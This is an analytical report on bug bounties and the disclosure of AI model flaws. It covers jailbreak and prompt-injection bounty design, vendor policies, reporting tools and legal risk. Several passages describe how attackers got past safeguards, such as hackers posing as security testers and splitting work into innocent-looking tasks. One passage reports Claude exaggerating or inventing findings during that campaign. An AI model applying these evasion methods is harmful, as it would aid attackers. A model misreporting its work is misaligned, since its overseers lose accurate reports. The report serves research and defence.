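A vendor that wants more flaws can pay its existing researchers more or attract new ones. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that people soon run out of flaws they can find in one place. They studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and modeled a researcher's expected payoff as the chance of reaching a given number of flaws multiplied by the total reward for them. If k is the number of flaws one person has found in a program, then:

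- chance of getting that far ∝ k^−1.85
- total reward ∝ k^1.40
- expected payoff ∝ k^−0.45

The rewards rise, but not fast enough to make up for the falling chance of success. By the tenth flaw, the expected payoff is about 35% of that for the first. For a researcher who works across many programs, the chance of success falls more slowly and the expected payoff rises gradually, in proportion to k^0.19. Moving to another program therefore makes sense, especially a new one where nobody has yet found the easy flaws.

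Maillart and colleagues estimated that each new bounty program reduced reports to every existing program by about one a month. Sridhar and Ng, who had more data and included private programs, found no clear effect. If Maillart and colleagues are right, a vendor may do better to recruit new people than to keep raising rewards for the same ones. They also suggest raising rewards temporarily after a major update, when there is new code to search.

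But new researchers often find flaws that others have already found. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compares activity on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, before and during the pandemic, which left many people with free time. Between March to May 2019 and the same months of 2020, the number of active researchers rose by 72% and valid reports rose by 172%, from 9,525 to 25,864. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36% to 16%, because most of the additional reports described flaws that someone else had already reported. Paid reports therefore rose by only about a fifth, from about 3,400 to 4,100.

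The average reward per valid report, counting duplicates as zero, fell by about two-thirds to $122. Competition was strongest in the public programs, where only 7% of valid reports earned anything. Many newcomers left, and those who joined in spring 2020 submitted 89% fewer reports a year later.

Zrahia and colleagues think the extra researchers could have found many more flaws if companies had opened more programs for them to search. HackerOne seems to have had less trouble, as its monthly reports rose by 28% that spring compared with January and February, and the number of payouts rose by 29%, according to SC Magazine's *New report suggests the bug bounty business is recession proof*.

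A higher bounty could cause the same crowding if it attracted many beginners. Google seems to have avoided this in 2024 because it raised bounties most for difficult targets and the number of newcomers hardly changed.

### Flaws that bounties miss

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* cites research showing that more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 had no bounty program by 2021, and many companies that have one restrict it to selected systems. A researcher who finds a flaw in an excluded system may get nothing for reporting it.

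Open-source projects often have no money for rewards, even when much of the internet depends on their code. The Heartbleed flaw, discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, affected about 18% of websites using secure connections, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. The companies that use such a library may not fund a bounty on it, because each would benefit if another company paid. Reward money would solve only part of the problem, because someone also has to check the reports and write the patches. Pesoli and colleagues point out that maintainers' funding and capacity do not automatically grow with the number of reports.

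Old products also get less attention. Sridhar and Ng found that programs in the oldest quarter of their data received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those in the youngest quarter, a large difference when the median was four. Yet old code can still contain flaws, such as the 2002 mistake in libxslt, which survived more than a decade of Chrome bounties. A vendor that no longer sells or updates a product has even less reason to pay for flaws in it.

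Bounties are also poorly suited to flaws that take months to find. Suppose a researcher expects six months of work to give a 25% chance of earning Google's top reward. The expected payment is about $25,000, but there is a 75% chance of earning nothing, and someone else may report the flaw first. Few people can afford that risk. Most researchers on HackerOne worked part-time, and the median bounty was $800. The Google study may understate how well higher rewards attract such work, since it followed the program for only six months after the change. Google also pays some established researchers a retainer, plus bonuses for what they find, so they earn something even when a long search fails.

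## Why flaws in AI models are harder to define, report and fix

Google can usually tell whether a report about Chrome describes a real flaw, and it can then fix the flaw. A vendor that receives a report about an AI model may be unable to do either. Programmers write a browser's code, so an engineer can trace a failure to a mistake in it. A model's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training, and a flaw rarely comes from a single weight that an engineer could correct. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than flaws in code, yet can be easy to exploit.

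The difficulty mainly applies to jailbreaks and prompt injections. If a bug in an AI company's ordinary software lets one customer read another's chats, engineers can fix it as they would any other software bug.

### Reproducing a jailbreak

The first step in triage is to reproduce the flaw. The same input to the same version of a program generally gives the same result, though some code flaws are erratic. But a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so a jailbreak may succeed on one try and fail on the next. The vendor may also have changed the model or its filters in the meantime without telling users. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers need to know the exact version, how the finder accessed the model (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the finder's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's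 name or leave the finder to guess what else matters.

Testers therefore measure success rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, estimates the chance that one attack gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one in 50 would succeed about 51% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a method once will often resist it again, and the vendor may ban the user. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the models' safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

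The testing nonprofit FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology, so even a universal jailbreak can fail on some requests (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

### Flaw or feature?

A vendor that can reproduce a jailbreak may still deny that it is a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each vendor's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which tell finders where to send reports. They found no public channel for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. They sorted 422 passages from those policies by topic and used archived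 versions to trace changes back to 2018.

The table shows how often the 48 policies accept or exclude some of the main kinds of flaw. The figures in the last column are minimums, because one policy may mention the same kind twice.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted | Policies that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% | at least 39 |
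| Model extraction (copying a secret model) | 9 | 1 | 90% | at least 38 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% | at least 41 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% | at least 34 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% | at least 26 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% | at least 37 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% | at least 41 |

Vendors are most willing to accept reports of flaws that would also count as flaws in ordinary software, or that threaten the vendors' own property. A prompt injection harms the vendor's customer, much as a browser flaw does, whereas in a jailbreak the customer is the attacker and any victim is someone else. Google says it excludes jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the user's own session. For AI flaws of all kinds, eight vendors exclude reports that show too little security impact, seven exclude reports of expected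 model behavior, and five exclude reports of results that nobody can reproduce consistently.

Piao and colleagues compare the issue to spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive message. The comparison is weaker for a model that can supply knowledge its user lacks, and it leaves out the safeguards many vendors have installed against harmful requests. A jailbreak that defeats one of those safeguards lets people do what the vendor meant to prevent, which makes it a flaw even if the vendor has good reasons not to pay for reports of it. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies leaned toward this view in September 2025, when they thought bounties for safeguard bypasses could help in the same way as disclosure programs for software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

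Of the 264 vendors, Piao and colleagues class 46 as proactive because they say how to report at least some AI flaws. Eight of those, including OpenAI, sent finders to a separate channel that paid nothing. Another 115 accept security reports without mentioning AI. The remaining 103 are classed as restrictive, comprising the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse all AI reports. Vendors whose policies do not mention AI may still fix AI flaws, as the coding tool Cursor did with a prompt injection.

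The data end in August 2025. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among leading developers, had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks. Both writers look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from the better channels they call for.

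### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

People who agree that a jailbreak works may still disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone three days after the release.

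Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, which would mean the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic then published a draft severity scale that rates a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. In one example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak is rated serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A jailbreak can therefore become harmless without anyone fixing it, whereas a Chrome flaw that lets attackers run code is dangerous whether or not other browsers have similar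 flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar scale for all vendors. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A vendor can fix a jailbreak by training the model further to refuse, or by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks suspicious ones. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Some increase in wrongly blocked requests is hard to avoid, because disguised harmful requests look like innocent ones and a stricter classifier blocks more of both. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests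 that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous. It still thinks that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible."

Vendors disagree about how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. Google has argued that content problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, which supports their claim for known techniques. Google's point applies better to the underlying weakness, which someone could still exploit with a different technique.

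AI companies that run models on their own servers can deploy fixes more easily than browser makers, who have to wait for users to install each patch. A new misuse classifier applies to every customer at once, and attackers cannot download it to work out what it fixes.

### Getting a report to the right people

Finders often do not know where to send a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Someone who finds a flaw in an app may not even know which company's model it runs on.

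Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American research organization, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Someone who finds a method that affects several models may have to enter much the same information many times.

Some of the same researchers had argued for better reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, follows that paper's broad definition of a flaw, which covers any conditions or behavior that allow a violation of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Under this definition, people can report a jailbreak without settling whether it is a security flaw, but that question still matters when someone has to decide who will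 pay for it.

The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow. The form requires only six fields, which cover basics such as the affected system, a description and the type of harm. Finders can add steps for reproducing the flaw, success rates, evidence, a session number that helps the vendor find its records, and their plans for publication.

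FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a report that a recipient's software can read and sort. It suggests recipients based on which models are affected, including the models' developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The finder chooses among them, and the tool sends the report to all the chosen recipients at once without keeping a copy. CERT/CC can then contact other affected vendors, as it does for software flaws.

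Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of the tool on flaws those researchers had found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool produces more reports or faster fixes. It also relies on vendors to act on the reports they receive.

### One method, several vendors

Sharing reports matters because many jailbreaks work on more than one company's model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs. This makes it hard to fund the work of finding them. Suppose a method affects four companies, blocking it is worth $30,000 to each, and finding it costs $80,000. Blocking it is worth $120,000 to the four combined, which justifies the work, but no company would fund it alone.

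The finder could in principle collect a bounty from all four companies, but most vendors do not pay for jailbreaks, and the secrecy terms of some bounties leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company. A vendor that learns of the method first has little commercial reason to warn its competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI systems, is an exception because it covers models from many companies. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks out of ten, and one that affects all of five vendors scores two points more than an otherwise identical one that affects only one of them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have an agreement to share information, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose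 an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and pay finders from a common fund. The clearinghouse would solve the problem in the example if companies contributed, but each would still prefer the others to pay.

### Is a jailbreak worth stockpiling?

A software exploit usually runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor cannot see it, but a jailbreak of a hosted model runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can therefore log every use, block the method and ban the account. The jailbreak may also stop working when a new model replaces the old one.

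Suppose a jailbreak is worth $10,000 to its owner for each month it works. Its expected total value is $20,000 if it has a 50% chance each month of still working the next, and $100,000 if that chance is 90%. But a buyer who could get an equivalent jailbreak for a few hundred dollars has no reason to pay either amount.

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, using combinations of more than 60 published techniques. Finding one cost about $58 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search failed on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of effort, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Better safeguards therefore make the few remaining jailbreaks more valuable, which gives their finders more reason to keep or sell them.

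How much a jailbreak helps attackers also depends on what other models they can use. In spring 2026, a US government evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, according to *Policy Pulse*. If that gap holds, a jailbreak that unlocks today's best hacking model will lose much of its advantage in less than a year, even if it stays secret.

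Suspected state hackers have used a jailbreak successfully without needing to stockpile it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers pretended to work for security firms that were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, although it sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up.

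The group's sustained activity led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts, but by then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Even a short-lived jailbreak can be useful to spies, because they keep what they have already stolen. This one was also little more than a cover story, so the group lost almost nothing when it stopped working.

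This is Anthropic's account of a campaign it caught. A group that used a jailbreak rarely, for a few valuable tasks, would be harder to notice, so the model's vendor might never report it. The evidence therefore cannot rule out that more careful users are stockpiling jailbreaks.

### Models that vendors cannot recall

The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. It can release a safer version later, but it cannot recall the old copies or see how people use them. A jailbreak that works on an old copy can work forever. Such a jailbreak is still hardly worth stockpiling, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards altogether.

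Prompt injections are different, because the attacker needs to fool a model that somebody else is running. If a company uses an open-weight model to read its email, the model's developer has no logs that would show an attack, and a fix helps only if the company installs it. A secret prompt injection against that system could last for years, much like a flaw in old software. But some open models are so easy to fool that an attacker doesn't need a secret prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

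## Bounties for jailbreaks: design, payouts and results

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. A software bounty can accept any flaw people find, because engineers mostly agree on what a flaw is. They often disagree about what counts as a jailbreak, so both companies set a fixed challenge and pay people who beat it.

### How the challenge works

The company writes a short list of forbidden questions, usually five to ten, about biological or chemical weapons. To win the top prize, an entrant must find one method that gets the model to answer all of them. People apply in advance, and the company picks those with relevant experience. Entrants sign a secrecy agreement that covers the questions and anything they discover. A grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer is detailed enough to count.

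*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's grader worked in its first large trial. A model without safeguards answered the questions, and an AI system turned its answers into checklists of key facts. An entrant's answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average answer from the model without safeguards. Entrants had a clear target, but they could win money by satisfying the grader without getting much useful help from the model being tested. Most of the best reports did this, for example with very long answers that picked up points through volume.

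Anthropic asks for a universal jailbreak because it worries most about people with little scientific training, who would need correct help at many stages of making a weapon. If a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of getting a good answer at each of ten stages, it gets all ten right only about 0.6% of the time. The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions still exposes gaps in the protection. A capable attacker might also need help with only one stage. Anthropic partly met this objection by paying smaller amounts for partial success.

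### Anthropic's trials

The 2024 trial tested a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people through HackerOne. About 183 of them made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, with more for each question answered, so it still paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. One report appeared to have won, but Anthropic traced its success to a bug in how it had installed the classifiers. The prototype was also far too strict for everyday use, as it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

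In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people passed at least one level and spent about 3,700 hours in total. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including $25,000 for the two who qualified for neither advertised prize.

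Breaking the demo was easier than carrying out a real attack in some ways. Entrants could check their answers with the grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and block new methods.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later bounty rounds against four versions of the system, each with eight questions. The third column gives the number of jailbreaks that got answers to at least six of the eight.

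| System | Queries by entrants | Answered at least six | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them, and the one that beat the combined classifier took 100 hours. These figures exclude the time other people spent without success.

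For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. It also added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer, whereas under the 2024 rules entrants had little reason to improve an answer past the halfway mark. Anthropic gave entrants practice questions with the grader's checklists, which improved their reports.

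Anthropic now accepts reports year-round. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biology questions. Accepted entrants can test the latest model and classifiers for free. They may say they are taking part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The program's page doesn't list results or total payments.

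### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who used a single prompt to get the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial success.

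A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes for breaking GPT-5, but the winning prompt also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation system. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five and no longer listed the $10,000 prize. Fewer questions can make the challenge much easier. If a method had an independent 80% chance of success on each question, it would succeed on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. The new questions may have been harder, though.

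On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned these occasional rounds into a standing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must still sign a secrecy agreement. OpenAI did not report in its announcements how many people entered any round, how long they worked, or whether anyone won, and it does not appear to have published this elsewhere.

The $50,000 reward is well below the maximum for flaws in OpenAI's ordinary software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional critical flaw can now earn a base bounty of $100,000, plus bonuses. But other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn at most $30,000 before bonuses, so a universal jailbreak can earn more than a serious software flaw.

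### Paying for harm to users

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a separate, public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers prompt injections that make someone's AI agent leak private information or do something harmful. It also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of the company's secrets and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

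Google similarly excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections as such from its AI bug bounty, but it rewards reports of some kinds of damage that a prompt injection can cause. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest base reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search or Gemini. Google asks people to report harmful answers through buttons in its products, and it doesn't pay for those reports.

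Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Harm is hard to judge when a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Reviewers can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. There may also be endlessly many jailbreaks, in which case buying one would barely reduce the supply. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find better ways of judging harm and spotting duplicates.

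Google has published more results than OpenAI. In its first year of rewarding reports of AI flaws, it received more than 140, acted on about one in six and paid over $50,000. Its total payments for AI flaws had passed $430,000 by the time it launched its dedicated AI program in 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, most of it went to participants in that event.

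In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared seven AI companies' bounties for universal jailbreaks. Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. The institute found no bounty at xAI (now SpaceXAI) or at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. It did not assess Microsoft.

Companies can also pay for attacks on their models by sponsoring someone else's contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the startup Reflection AI put up $300,000 in October 2026 for a prompt-injection competition run by Gray Swan. Sharing the prize fund also eases the free-rider problem.

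### Are the safety bounties too small and too strict?

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues that these programs are too narrow. It reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had made only six awards since July 2025 and that recent awards averaged $250, the minimum.

The July 2025 start date appears to be wrong. OpenAI began its biology bounty that month, but announced this program on March 25, 2026. Within days of the launch, the technology news site DIGIT found two awards averaging $500. The average could then be $250 only if those two awards were no longer in the three-month period it covers, which would date the post's figures to late June 2026 or later. Six awards in a little over three months is about two a month, compared with one every two months if the program had started in July 2025.

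That is still slow compared with OpenAI's security bounty, which had rewarded 409 flaws since April 2023, or almost 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. But the security awards averaged only $591 in early 2026, so the safety program isn't the only one with small payments. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the safety program, or OpenAI may be avoiding payments. These explanations are hard to tell apart because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects.

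The post's strongest complaint is about OpenAI's reproducibility rule, which requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. If an attacker plants an injection that works 1% of the time on a web page that 10,000 AI agents read, it still hijacks about 100 of them. A jailbreak with the same success rate could be enough for a terrorist who can keep trying it.

Companies have a practical reason to set a minimum success rate. Google's reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a report is false, whether they are testing it incorrectly, or whether the attack works only once in a hundred tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, a reviewer needs five tries if it works half the time, but 299 if it works 1% of the time. A company could automate those tries and scale the reward to the success rate. In OpenAI's launch announcement, the 50% threshold applies only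 to prompt injections and data theft. The announcement also quotes a rule that allows less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the finder can show they are not a fluke.

The post also criticizes the private biology programs for admitting only experienced people and requiring secrecy agreements. It proposes a supervised test through which newcomers could qualify, and says companies should publish examples of accepted and rejected reports. Google already lets people publish the flaws they find once it has had time to fix them, under the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence." But Google doesn't buy jailbreaks, and publishing a working method for getting weapons advice is riskier than publishing a flaw that engineers have fixed. That risk is a weaker reason for secrecy once a company has blocked the method, but Anthropic's secrecy terms still apply after that point.

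The post proposes paying for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, including dangerous answers. According to the post, OpenAI excludes forbidden content because such problems are complex and ordinary security fixes don't solve them. This explains why a jailbreak may take longer to fix, but is a weaker reason not to pay someone who finds a serious one. OpenAI's biology program pays for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content.

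### What an unclaimed prize shows

If nobody wins, the model may be hard to break, or too few capable people may have tried. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of T hours of searching, counting everyone's failed attempts, and that each hour has the same chance of success. The chance that nobody finds one in H hours is then:

P(no winner) = e^(−H/T)

The table applies this to the estimated effort against Anthropic's production version and its 2024 prototype.

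| Average search needed (T) | No winner in 1,736 hours (production) | No winner in 4,720 hours (prototype) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 0.9% |
| 3,700 hours | 63% | 28% |
| 10,000 hours | 84% | 62% |

The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that the prototype would usually have taken more than 1,000 hours to break, but much weaker evidence on whether it would have taken 3,700 hours or 10,000. In the February demo, entrants found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the 2024 prototype had been equally easy to break, it would still have had a 28% chance of surviving its longer trial.

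The comparison between Anthropic's later systems has the same weakness. Entrants found four universal jailbreaks of the older design in 695,000 queries and none of the production version in 198,000. At the older design's rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the production version is stronger. The production version also did better on the count of jailbreaks that answered at least six questions, but a result as good as that would occur about 12% of the time with no improvement.

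The formula also gives everyone's hours equal weight, when a few people may be far better at this than the rest. If one researcher in 50 could break a system, a random group of 183 would have a 97.5% chance of including at least one who could. If only one in 200 could, the chance would be 60%, and giving the other entrants more time would not help. Cunningham and colleagues report such a case, in which nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

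Recruiting such experts may be getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to attack leading models now that the work requires more technical skill. At the time of the company's first public contest in 2024, contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day.

The prize may also be too small to pay for the search. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a $35,000 reward comes to about $9.50 an hour. Professionals could earn more elsewhere, so a prize can go unclaimed because few of them looked. Someone could also find a jailbreak and decide not to report it. Outsiders can't calculate an hourly rate for OpenAI's biology rounds because they don't know how many hours people spent or whether there was a winner.

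### When only the first winner gets paid

OpenAI's first three biology rounds promised $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak. This limits what the company can owe, but it gives entrants little reason to help one another. Suppose two people each have half of a working method. They could work together and get $12,500 each, but whoever explains their half first risks the other finishing alone and taking the whole prize. The secrecy agreement also stops entrants from asking outsiders for help.

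The rule also makes the work a gamble. With 100 equally skilled entrants and a 50% chance that anyone wins, each would earn $125 on average. For 20 hours of work, that is about $6 an hour, not counting any award for partial success.

When a bounty goes only to the first winner, someone who later finds a different jailbreak has no guarantee of being paid for reporting it. The company may then block the first method and leave the second one working. Anthropic's current program avoids this by offering a reward for each new universal jailbreak. In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI no longer mentions a first winner, but it doesn't promise to pay later ones either.

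A company that pays for every new method faces Google's problem of deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. It could test this by blocking the first method and trying the second again. If the second still works, the company has learned from the report about a gap that its first fix missed.

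## Legal risk, credit and secrecy agreements

People who could earn a bounty may still not look for flaws, or may keep quiet about one they find, because the vendor might sue them, close their account, ignore their report or forbid them to talk about it.

### What bug hunters say they want

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked bug bounty hunters what attracts them and what puts them off. They first surveyed 56 hunters, who listed everything they consider, and condensed the answers into 54 factors. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated how much each factor mattered. The researchers also interviewed 24 people.

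The researchers did not average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely." They looked only at which of two factors each person rated higher, and used this to estimate a worth for every factor:

Chance of preferring factor j to factor k = worth of j / (worth of j + worth of k)

A factor with twice the worth of another would win two-thirds of such comparisons.

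Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits for bug hunters, and reputation ranked near the bottom. When choosing between programs, hunters cared most about scope, meaning which systems they may test. Their biggest complaint was poor communication, such as vendors that did not respond and disputes over how serious a flaw was.

The high ranking for money is consistent with the finding that total reports barely rise with bounties, since people may insist on being paid without working much harder when the pay is higher. The low ranking for reputation is harder to reconcile with the race model described earlier, in which a vendor can replace part of a bounty with public credit. But most of the 159 probably came from a group who already had public reports to their names. Students and academics, who need publications, may value credit more.

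Vendors may be able to attract hunters more cheaply by answering reports promptly than by paying more. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the AI vendors' policies that mention AI flaws include service commitments, such as response times, compared with 31% of the policies that don't mention AI flaws.

Hunters also said legal protection mattered to them. The surveys probably understate how much, because they covered people who already took part in bounties and missed those who stayed away because they feared legal action.

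### What US law leaves open

Someone looking for flaws in a browser can run it on their own computer, but testing a website or a hosted AI model means using the owner's computers, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 can apply. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has been given. It also lets companies sue if they lose at least $5,000, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count toward that amount.

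The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not clearly define authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not violate the act by searching it for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a written rule, such as a website's terms of service, can limit access, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

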